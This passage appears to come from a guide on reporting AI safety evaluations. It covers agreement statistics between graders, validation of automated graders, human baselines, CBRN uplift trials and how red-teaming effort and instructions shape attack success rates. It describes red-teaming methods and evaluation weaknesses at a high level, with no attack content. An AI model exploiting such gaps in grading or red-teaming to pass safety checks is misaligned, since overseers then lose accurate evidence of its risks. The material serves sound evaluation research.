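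### Five agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of responses to which both graders gave the same score:

percentage agreement = matching scores / responses scored by both = 184 / 200 = 92%

Anyone can understand it, so it works well as a quick summary, but careless graders can score highly on it. If A and B had each flagged 12 responses at random, they would still have agreed on about 88.7% of the 200, because most responses would have received two "safe" verdicts by luck:

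chance agreement = (0.06 × 0.06) + (0.94 × 0.94) = 0.887

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. It suits two graders who sort responses into categories. With so few unsafe verdicts, the estimate's 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.04 to 0.54. GRRAS covers reporting this uncertainty, but STREAM doesn't.

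Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled among the responses. In the example it is also 0.29. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of graders, with gaps where a grader skipped a response, and with ordered scales, on which a 0 against a 4 should count as a bigger disagreement than a 3 against a 4.

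Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Researchers often use it when nearly all items fall into one category. In the example, AC1 is 0.91.

The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as ratings of how much a response would help an attacker. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses rather than from the graders. It has several versions, which can give very different results. Suppose grader A scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and grader B scores them 2, 3 and 4. The "consistency" version is a perfect 1, because B is always exactly one point higher. The "absolute agreement" version is 0.67. If a score of 3 or more means a response is dangerous, A found one dangerous response and B found two, so a developer with a fixed danger threshold should use the absolute agreement version and name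 it in the report.

### Kappa and AC1 when harm is rare

On the same 200 responses, agreement between graders looks poor by kappa (0.29) and excellent by AC1 (0.91), only because the two statistics estimate chance agreement differently.

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if graders assigned their usual share of "unsafe" verdicts at random. Since 94% of verdicts are "safe", the graders would agree 88.7% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 92% is 3.3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is about 0.29.

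Gwet reasoned that agreement is accidental only when a grader guesses, and that a lopsided split between the categories is a sign of little guessing. For two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of responses marked unsafe. Here *p* is 0.06, so the estimate is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 11.3%. That leaves 88.7 percentage points of possible agreement beyond chance, of which the graders achieved 80.7.

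AC1 can be high mainly because graders agree on safe responses, many of which may be obvious refusals. If A and B had each flagged 12 responses with none in common, they would still agree on 176 of the 200 responses (88%), and AC1 would be 0.86, while kappa would be −0.06. Their failure to agree on any dangerous response would be a serious problem for a safety claim, and a developer that reported only AC1 would hide it.

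Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it can be low even when the graders are good. If two graders each judge 97% of both safe and unsafe responses correctly and make their mistakes independently, their kappa will be about 0.88 when half the responses are unsafe, but only about 0.37 when 2% are. When unsafe responses are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

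This is why fixed cut-offs for kappa are misleading. The most popular ones come from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The two skilled graders' agreement would be "almost perfect" on one set of responses and "fair" on another. A developer could also reach a higher label by adding responses so dangerous that no grader could miss them.

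The best solution is to publish the full table, which takes only four numbers for two graders and a yes-or-no verdict. Readers can then calculate any of these statistics, as well as agreement for each category. The graders gave 24 "unsafe" verdicts between them, and 8 of those (two for each of the four responses both graders called unsafe) matched, or 33%. For "safe" verdicts the figure is 96%. These two percentages describe the graders' agreement better than kappa or AC1 does. With three graders, the developer can report how many responses received zero, one, two and three "unsafe" votes.

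### Mistakes and differences of opinion

The 16 disputed responses could have different explanations. A may have misread "milligrams" as "grams", or B may have been tired. They may also have read equally carefully and disagreed about whether a vague hint counts as a usable step towards making a poison. More care would fix only the disputes caused by mistakes.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how common each kind is in a different field. TASTE tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each. When they worked alone, their preferences between two proposals matched only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and Baig and colleagues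 recorded the conversations. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for instance about how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
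| Unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, missing knowledge and confusing text explain about a third of the disagreements. Better instructions or more time might have prevented many of these. Differences in expectations and priorities explain 44%. Toxicologists with a clear rubric would probably have fewer such differences, but some would remain, since even experts can disagree about how much a partial recipe would help a novice.

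When two graders, A and B, disagree, a developer can check whether the cause is noise or a difference in standards by giving each grader some of the same responses again a few weeks later. If A passes half of the responses A flagged the first time, much of the disagreement is noise. If A flags them all again, A is probably applying a stricter standard than B. The developer should then report both standards, because an average may not represent anyone's view.

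### When graders agree and are wrong

Both graders can also make the same mistake. If neither toxicologist has worked on chemical weapons, both may pass a workable method for spreading a poison. Both would also pass it if the rubric defined danger too narrowly. The 180 responses that A and B both passed could include several such mistakes, and no agreement statistic would reveal them.

Automated graders can agree closely with each other too. In *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of time-sensitive safety awareness in conversational assistants, two automated graders gave the same verdict on 952 of 986 responses (96.6%, kappa 0.93). When a person checked another set of labels from the study, kappa was only 0.53. The two figures cover different responses, so the difference can't be attributed to the graders alone. The study correctly presents the 96.6% only as a measure of consistency between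 automated graders.

A developer needs someone with different knowledge to look for mistakes that both toxicologists made. A weapons specialist could read a random sample of the 180 responses that both passed. If the specialist read 60 and found none unsafe, up to about nine of the 180 (5%) could still be unsafe. That is a lot compared with the 12 that each toxicologist flagged, so the specialist should ideally read all 180.

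### Settling disagreements

The developer still needs one verdict for each of the 16 disputed responses. Depending on those verdicts, the final count of unsafe responses could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

A majority vote needs a third grader, who has to read only the disputed responses because two matching votes decide the rest. At the experts' pay and speed in the earlier example, that would cost $480. Voting works best when graders are about equally good and make independent mistakes. It works badly when one grader knows something the others don't, because the others can outvote the only person who recognised a danger. The same can happen with automated graders. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) combined three of them by majority vote and matched a set of reference labels 88% of the time, compared with 89% for the best of the three alone. The reference labels came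 from another language model rather than from people, so this is only modest evidence against voting.

Discussion lets graders correct misreadings and share knowledge, but the main risk is that a confident or senior person may win the argument without being right. Baig and colleagues tested discussion by splitting the four researchers for each proposal into two pairs and comparing one pair's preferences with the other's. Among preferences researchers held with strong confidence, agreement with the other pair was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%. They conclude that discussion adds information that averaging doesn't.

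That conclusion may be right, but the evidence is thin. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons. Researchers could also revise their confidence after talking, so the "strong confidence" group wasn't the same before and after. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were solid without improving the opinions much. If so, a developer that holds discussions should also ask graders how confident they are.

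With senior adjudication, one experienced person decides every dispute. This is quick, and it makes sense when that person knows more than the graders. However, the adjudicator in the example would determine whether the unsafe rate is 2% or 10%, so readers need to know the adjudicator's qualifications and employer. The adjudicator also shouldn't know which grader gave which verdict.

Averaging suits numerical scores, especially when the developer mainly wants to compare two models and individual mistakes will roughly cancel out. It is poor at detecting rare dangers, because several reassuring scores outweigh one expert's alarming score.

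For severe harms, a developer may prefer to count a response as harmful if any grader flags it. This is cautious, but false alarms become more common as the panel grows. If each grader wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, independently of the others, a panel of five will flag about 14% of them.

No method is best for every purpose, but the developer should choose one before grading starts and keep the original verdicts. Otherwise it could try several methods and publish the most flattering result. A good report might read:

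> Two toxicologists independently read all 200 responses. Both marked the same 4 unsafe, and each marked another 8 that the other passed. Both passed the remaining 180. Agreement was 92% (kappa 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.54). Under a rule we fixed before grading, a third toxicologist read the 16 disputed responses, mixed with 24 that both had passed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. She judged 9 of the 16 unsafe and none of the 24. We therefore count 13 of the 200 responses as unsafe (6.5%). Counting every response that either of the first two graders marked unsafe would give 20 (10%). Five of the disputes came from misreadings and 11 from different views of how much detail makes a step "usable".

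The third toxicologist would need one working day to grade the 40 responses, at a cost of $1,200. The safe rate falls only from 94% to 93.5%, but readers now know that it depends heavily on how "usable" is defined and can ask to see the rubric.

### Checking automated graders against people

Agreement statistics are also useful when people check a sample of an automated grader's verdicts, but the strength of this evidence depends on how the developer ran the check.

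*HealthBench*, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and scoring criteria written by 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 grades each response against the criteria. To validate this grading, Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' grades on a small set of criteria that several physicians had approved. They also measured how well each physician's grades matched those of the other physicians. In five of the benchmark's seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' grades better than the average physician did.

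Reporting how often the physicians agreed with each other is a strength. An automated grader that matches people 75% of the time is poor if people match each other 95% of the time, but about as good as can be expected if they match each other 75% of the time. Morabito and colleagues made a similar comparison for a model that classified users' messages as collaborative or directive. The model's agreement with human annotators was only fair, but the annotators' agreement with each other was only moderate.

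A grader that matches the average physician can still be wrong, particularly where physicians disagree a lot. The check didn't cover most of HealthBench's criteria, which each apply to a single conversation. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes helped OpenAI's models more than others, which matters because OpenAI used its own model to grade a test on which it compares its models with competitors'.

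Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, published a table of the grader's errors. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can keep track of a long data analysis, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro marks each answer correct or incorrect. Three annotators each checked 150 answers. They saw the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the automated verdict. They agreed with the grader on 419 of 450 answers (93.1%, kappa 0.86):

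| | Person: correct | Person: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader: correct | 207 | 22 |
| Automated grader: incorrect | 9 | 212 |

The grader was too generous 22 times and too strict 9 times. If both mistakes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the grader probably inflates scores. Percentage agreement and kappa don't show this, because they would be the same if the 22 and the 9 were swapped. The macro F1 score, which Xu and colleagues also report, doesn't show it either.

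Xu and colleagues say they chose 225 answers the grader had marked correct and 225 it had marked incorrect, but the rows in the table add up to 229 and 221, a difference too small to matter much.

Two other limitations of the check matter more. Only one person read each answer, so the 93.1% can't be compared with how often humans agree with each other, and some of the 31 mismatches may be the annotators' mistakes. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the five models being tested. It came last, which is somewhat reassuring, but a breakdown of the grading errors by model would show whether it graded its own answers more leniently.

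The even split between "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts is a sensible way to find both kinds of error, but it makes the headline figures hard to apply elsewhere. The distortion is small in LongDS because the five models averaged about 41%, and correcting for the errors would lower that average by only one or two points. It is much larger when nearly every response passes.

Suppose a developer checks a safety grader the same way and gets the same table, with "safe" in place of "correct". About 9.6% of the responses the grader passes (22 of 229) are unsafe. If it passed 188 of the 200 high-risk responses, around 18 of those are probably unsafe, along with nearly all of the 12 it failed. The true unsafe rate would be about 15%, although the grader failed only 6% of the responses and had a kappa of 0.86. Its kappa would be about 0.51 in a sample with the natural mix of verdicts.

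A purely random sample may contain too few unsafe responses to measure precisely how many the grader catches. If 6% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 200 will contain about 12. A grader that catches 11 of them has a detection rate of 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 99%. The developer can include more of the responses that the grader failed or found borderline, as long as it reports how it chose them and weights the results to match the real mix of responses. It also needs a large sample of the responses the grader passed, because any unsafe responses the grader missed are among them.

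People who check an automated grader shouldn't see its verdicts first. Xu and colleagues also used an AI agent to classify the causes of wrong answers, and checked its work in two ways. Annotators who chose a category without seeing the agent's label matched it 81.5% of the time. Annotators who judged whether the label was right after seeing it and its supporting evidence accepted it 89% of the time. The second group had different cases, some of them chosen because they were hard to classify, which should have lowered agreement. Agreement was higher instead, so the label probably swayed some of the annotators.

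Who supplies the human labels also matters. Erez and colleagues validated an automated grader that decides whether attacks on a model succeeded, using labels from one of the paper's own authors. The grader agreed with those labels on 93% of 200 responses (kappa 0.85), almost the same as the agreement reported for LongDS. Its errors were mostly in the opposite direction from those in LongDS. It counted 10 failed attacks as successes and missed only 4 real successes, so it made models look slightly more vulnerable than they were. Erez and colleagues also found that changing the grader, while keeping the attacks and responses the same, could change the reported success rate by more than 20 percentage points for some kinds of attack.

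In a safety claim, a grader that tends to overestimate danger is usually less worrying than one that tends to underestimate it. Publishing the error table would let readers see in which direction the grader errs.

### How human disagreement limits a score

When a benchmark's correct answers come from human judgments, disagreement between people also affects what a model's score means. The TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and models must pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which that researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in these pairs 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

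Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Judging the model against 100% would underrate it, because the researchers don't come close to that either. Individual models' scores are uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as only narrowly above chance, and the other models' scores are all compatible with guessing.

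The 77% is uncertain too. In many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. A more usual calculation gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Four proposals had appeared in so many pairs that Baig and colleagues had to drop some of those pairs, and the estimate could have ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which they dropped. All these figures apply only to pairs that passed the filters. The unfiltered figure was 53%, so it would be wrong to quote 77% as the rate at which safety researchers agree about proposals in general.

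The rate at which humans agree isn't a strict upper limit on a model's score. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and every researcher independently finds it with the same probability. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong. For them to agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A model that always chose the better proposal would therefore score about 87%, and would be marked wrong on the other 13%, where the answer key is wrong. The real researchers surely don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a model can clearly score above 77% without any error in the test.

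Each correct answer in TASTE is one person's preference, and two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' comparisons went against the official answer. A model could therefore gain points by learning those two people's tastes instead of learning to recognise good research. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' scores, some models reasoned this way, predicting a preference from the techniques that a particular researcher tended to like.

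## Reporting baselines, uplift trials and red teaming

Baig and colleagues had to estimate how people would score on TASTE to interpret the models' scores. Some evaluations have people do the whole task, to set a standard for the model or to measure how much the model helps them. These people, like red teamers, are participants rather than graders, so the conditions they work under can affect the result as much as their qualifications do.

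### Human baselines

Comparing a model with a human baseline is fair only if both took roughly the same test under comparable conditions. Often they didn't. People are expensive to test and get tired, so a developer may give them a tenth of the questions, or only those in their own field.

| Condition | How people and model can differ | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Items | People answer a sample or their own specialty; the model answers everything | Which items each answered, and both scores on the shared items |
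| Format | People fill in a survey; the model gets plain text | Changes to wording, order or answer format |
| Time | People have one afternoon; the model has several attempts | Time allowed and spent; number of runs, and whether the score is the average or the best |
| Tools | People work from memory; the model can search or run code | Internet, references, software, colleagues and AI available to each |
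| Incentives | People on a flat fee may rush | Pay, bonuses and any signs of low effort |

Experts and models can be tested under different conditions. An expert may need eight hours for a test that a model finishes in minutes, and holding the expert to the model's time wouldn't be very informative. But if a developer claims that its model can do a professional's job, the professionals in the baseline should have the references and software they use at work.

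McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented baseline of 15 experts. The experts had up to eight hours, could use the internet but not AI, and earned $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. They averaged 62% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%). In another invented example from the paper, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but reaches 63.7% with extra supporting software, higher resource limits and only the best of five runs counted. Depending on which score the developer reports, the model would look clearly worse than these experts or about as good. The higher score may be the relevant one, since an attacker can also try five times, but readers need to know that the experts had only one attempt.

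A weak human baseline can make a model seem more capable than it is. If the experts in the comparison are bored or rushed, the model looks better in an advertisement and more dangerous in a test for dangerous capabilities. A very strong baseline has the opposite effect. A developer that compares its model only with world-leading specialists can truthfully report that the model falls short of experts, even if it beats most people with a doctorate in the subject.

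Some tests have no human baseline, sometimes for good reasons. Export controls may restrict who can see the questions, or earlier models may already have far outperformed human experts. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain the omission and offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by independent specialists. A developer can also easily compare its model with a more capable one. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that if every model only has to look acceptable beside another model, nobody may notice how capable they have all become.

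### Physicians against MAI-DxO

Microsoft has published two comparisons between physicians and MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which one language model simulates a panel of five doctors. The pair is unusually informative because the physicians worked under different conditions in each.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The physician or system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. Another language model answers each request as the case file. If someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wasn't relevant. Nori and colleagues kept the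 56 most recent cases out of the system's development, partly to check whether models had memorised published cases.

The 21 physicians, from the US and the UK, had a median of 12 years' experience and diagnosed 20% of cases correctly. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly, or 85.5% when set up for maximum accuracy. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described the system's rate as more than four times that of experienced physicians. But The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians were all generalists and had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

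This rule isolates physicians' knowledge and reasoning, which are legitimate to measure, but it poorly reflects medical practice. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally look things up and then call a specialist.

The second version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalists with reference materials. Generalists without references got 22%, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*), which also says the references included textbooks and web search.

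| | Physicians, no references | Physicians with references | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, very hard cases | 20% | not given | 80% to 85.5% |
| 2026, very hard cases | 22% | 36% | 83% |
| 2026, emergency cases | not given | 47% | 80% |

The scores of the system and of physicians working from memory barely changed between the two versions. The important addition is the group of physicians with references, who did about 60% better than those without. This group also explains why news reports of the study gave different figures. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described MAI-DxO as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while the Korean report's subheading says 3.7 times. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines.

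Even against the stronger baseline, the system leads by 47 percentage points. The main remaining objection is to the choice of physicians. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard in a hospital, according to TechCrunch, a technology news site cited in the Korean report. Neither version shows how the system would compare with specialists or teams. On the emergency cases, which are more typical of what doctors see, the lead is smaller (33 points) but still large.

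In the 2025 study, the automated judge that decided which diagnoses were correct used o3, the OpenAI model that also powered MAI-DxO in the headline results, so it might have favoured the system. Nori and colleagues had in-house physicians regrade 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the physicians'. The regraders disagreed with the judge on only five of the 112, and in four of those the judge had been too strict, so favouritism can't explain much of the 60-point gap.

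The physicians ordered tests and visits costing an average of $2,963 per case. MAI-DxO spent less ($2,397) when it scored 80%, but far more ($7,184) when it scored 85.5%. King and Nori gave the 85% figure and then wrote that the system was more cost-effective than physicians. That is true per correct diagnosis, but readers could easily assume that the most accurate version also cost less per case than the physicians.

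### How to run and report an uplift trial

A model that beats experts on a test may still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with similar people who don't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial that Amazon ran before releasing a model. Non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans.

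For the chemical scenarios, Amazon defined "non-experts" as people who had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but hadn't completed a degree in one. This is much clearer than "novices", but it also limits the conclusion, since the trial can't show how much the model would help a chemistry graduate or someone with no science background.

A developer should randomly assign who gets the model, because otherwise the most motivated or technically able participants may end up with it. The developer should report how it made the assignment and describe the backgrounds of each group, since random assignment can still leave small groups unbalanced. For example, if 6 of 18 participants have laboratory experience and the developer randomly splits the 18 into two equal groups, there is about a 13% chance that at least five of the six land in the same group.

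Amazon's control participants could use the internet through a traditional search engine. Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results, so a control group that reads those answers also gets some help from a model. The developer should state what it blocked and how it checked. It should report how much the group given the model used it, and whether anyone taught them to use it well. As in any other test of dangerous capabilities, it should also state the exact model version and the active safeguards.

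Dropout can make a model seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose each group has 50 people and 10 in each succeed, so the model made no difference. In the control group, 20 of the unsuccessful participants give up because they find working without the model frustrating. If the developer leaves them out, the control group's success rate becomes 10 out of 30, or 33%, compared with 20% for the model group, and the model seems to have made people perform worse. The usual remedy is to analyse all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, and to report how many left each group and why.

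Amazon's graders didn't know which group had written a plan. Separate panels assessed the technical and operational parts, scoring each step for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Graders may recognize a plan copied from a chatbot by its style, so a developer should test this blinding too.

The trial measured two kinds of uplift. One group wrote plans with the model from the start, and Gupta and colleagues compared these with plans written without it. Another group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day, because people usually improve a plan when they have more time, and no group revised its plans without the model.

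Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. With four types of weapon and two kinds of uplift, there are at least eight comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 34%. This is one reason to fix the criteria in advance, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, and to report every comparison.

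Preregistration lets outsiders check that a developer set its criteria before testing. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer gives its criteria to the British and American government AI institutes before testing begins. The model moves to a higher risk tier if it meets three of five conditions, such as raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. A developer can still change its interpretation later, but it has to disclose the change.

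### Three trials with novices

Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 includes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only the internet and scored 25% on average. The other two groups also had a model with its safeguards removed, and averaged 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Each average had a margin of 11 to 13 points.

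The headline result was that participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group. This ratio is unstable because the control group's score is small and uncertain. If the control group's true score were at the top of its range (38%), the ratio would be 1.7, and if it were at the bottom (12%), the ratio would be above 5. With so few people, one unusually able control participant could noticeably change it. McCaslin and colleagues used this trial as an example of a test that can be very informative but may be of limited value if outsiders can't examine the methods.

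Two larger studies followed in 2026. Zhang and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had scores on four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three.

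In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. Their preregistered trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet only. The main outcome was completing a whole sequence of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the model group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

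These results are compatible. In the computer-based study, a model could often answer the question itself, and the novice only had to ask and pass on the answer. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. In a laboratory, someone also has to do the work by hand, and a good written explanation replaces only part of the practice. Anthropic's trial measured written plans, so it is closer to the computer-based study and provides little evidence about whether anyone could have carried out a plan.

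Models alone often beat novices with models, which also suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. A more skilled user might have gained more, so the 4.16 figure shouldn't be treated as a maximum.

### Why "no significant uplift" doesn't mean "no uplift"

A developer could accurately summarise the laboratory trial by writing that language models provided no significant uplift. But "significant" means only that a difference is too large to attribute easily to chance. A real effect can fail to reach significance if a trial has too few participants or successes.

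The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people succeeding with models and 5 of 76 without. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher. In relative terms, models could have cut the completion rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

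How reassuring the trial is depends on how large an increase would be worrying. The trial rules out the 30-point increase in McCaslin and colleagues' example by a wide margin, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of a small success rate, which could matter a lot if many people tried. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%. A developer should therefore publish the confidence interval and the smallest effect the trial could reliably have detected, and decide before the trial how large an effect would change its decision.

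Earlier null results need the same care. Gupta and colleagues describe a trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 64% of the time if the model made no difference. This doesn't mean there was a 64% chance of no uplift, and a trial with 15 teams could easily have missed a moderate uplift.

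Null results also go out of date quickly. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) says that an uplift trial with enough participants costs millions of dollars and that its result is out of date when the next model launches. It describes a partial solution from Jasper Götting, in which researchers would record in detail where the model helped participants and where it failed them, then look for benchmark questions that show the same pattern. Developers could run those questions cheaply on each new model. This seems promising, but someone would have to repeat the human trial occasionally to check that the benchmark still predicts its results.

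### What 400 experts and 5,000 hours leave out

Developers often summarise red teaming by the number of people involved and the hours they spent. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI reported about 400 experts and 5,000 hours. Such figures show that the developer put serious effort and money into the testing. The average was about 12.5 hours per expert, which is long enough to learn how a model tends to behave but short for developing a sophisticated attack.

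An average may describe nobody, though. If 390 people spent two hours each and the other 10 did the rest, those 10 worked for about 422 hours each. That would be a very different exercise from one in which everybody worked for a day and a half. Details elsewhere in a model card may help, but the totals alone leave out most of what a reader needs:

- Expertise. A chemist can recognise a dangerous answer but may know nothing about jailbreaks, and someone who is good at jailbreaks may be fooled by a recipe that wouldn't work.
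- Instructions. Red teamers told to look for help with weapons will probably find little about self-harm.
- Access. They may have had the finished product or a version without safeguards, and either unlimited attempts or a few dozen messages. Account bans could also have slowed them down.
- The stopping rule. They may have stopped after a fixed time, after the first success, or when the launch date arrived.
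- How anyone judged success. A model that agrees to explain how to build a bomb and then gives nonsensical instructions has failed by one standard and passed by another.

Suppose the 5,000 hours produced no successful attack of the most serious kind. Under the statistical "rule of three", if nothing happens in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, with 95% confidence. If each hour counts as one trial, the model could still fail as often as once every 1,667 hours. At that rate, if 10,000 people of similar skill each tried for an hour after the launch, about six could succeed. The hours aren't independent, since attackers build on what they have learned, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

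### How instructions shape what red teamers find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including how precisely they named the target harm, whether they gave examples and how long attackers had (from 30 minutes to two weeks). Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others included detailed categories of harm.

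They then tested how much instructions matter. They took five real sets of instructions written for people and had a language model adapt each to three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. Another instance of the same model followed the resulting 45 versions to attack five target models, and an automated judge scored 20,812 of the responses.

| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
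|---|---|
| Target harm: broad / intermediate / specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Including or omitting examples in the instructions could change a safety claim. With the same target models and attacker, one developer could report a success rate about 50% higher than another's. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions also shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions that produced it. Where publishing the instructions would be dangerous, they suggest describing them along the 13 dimensions.

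The figures on examples and definitions are less reliable than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues didn't add or remove these features themselves. The five original sets already differed in whether they had them, so other differences between the sets could explain the result. The attackers were also language models, which are known to be sensitive to wording, whereas people might ignore a clumsy instruction or ask what it means. The results were similar when a stronger model did the attacking, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human red teamers.

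The direction of the effects wasn't always obvious. On a well-guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those with instructions that named something more specific succeeded only about 5% of the time, apparently because naming a notorious danger triggered refusals. A developer that tests only the most frightening topics could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to vaguer requests.

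### How practitioners choose their judges

Someone also has to decide which attacks succeeded. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Most trusted human judgement more than automated judgement, but only eight used any human evaluation or inspection, mainly because of the volume of data. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations.

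Most interviewees gave no criterion for choosing annotators. One hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others relied on students or colleagues. One described his annotators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. Those are sensible requirements for identifying insults, but not for checking a chemical recipe. Another interviewee said that judging instructions for poison gas takes a professional, yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

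Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so these habits may not be typical of large AI companies, which can afford specialists. But companies also use public prompt collections, whose labels depend on the judgement of whoever was available. One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used set because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

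In the invented study, three toxicologists graded the responses, but somebody else had to write the prompts. The developer could describe that work like this:

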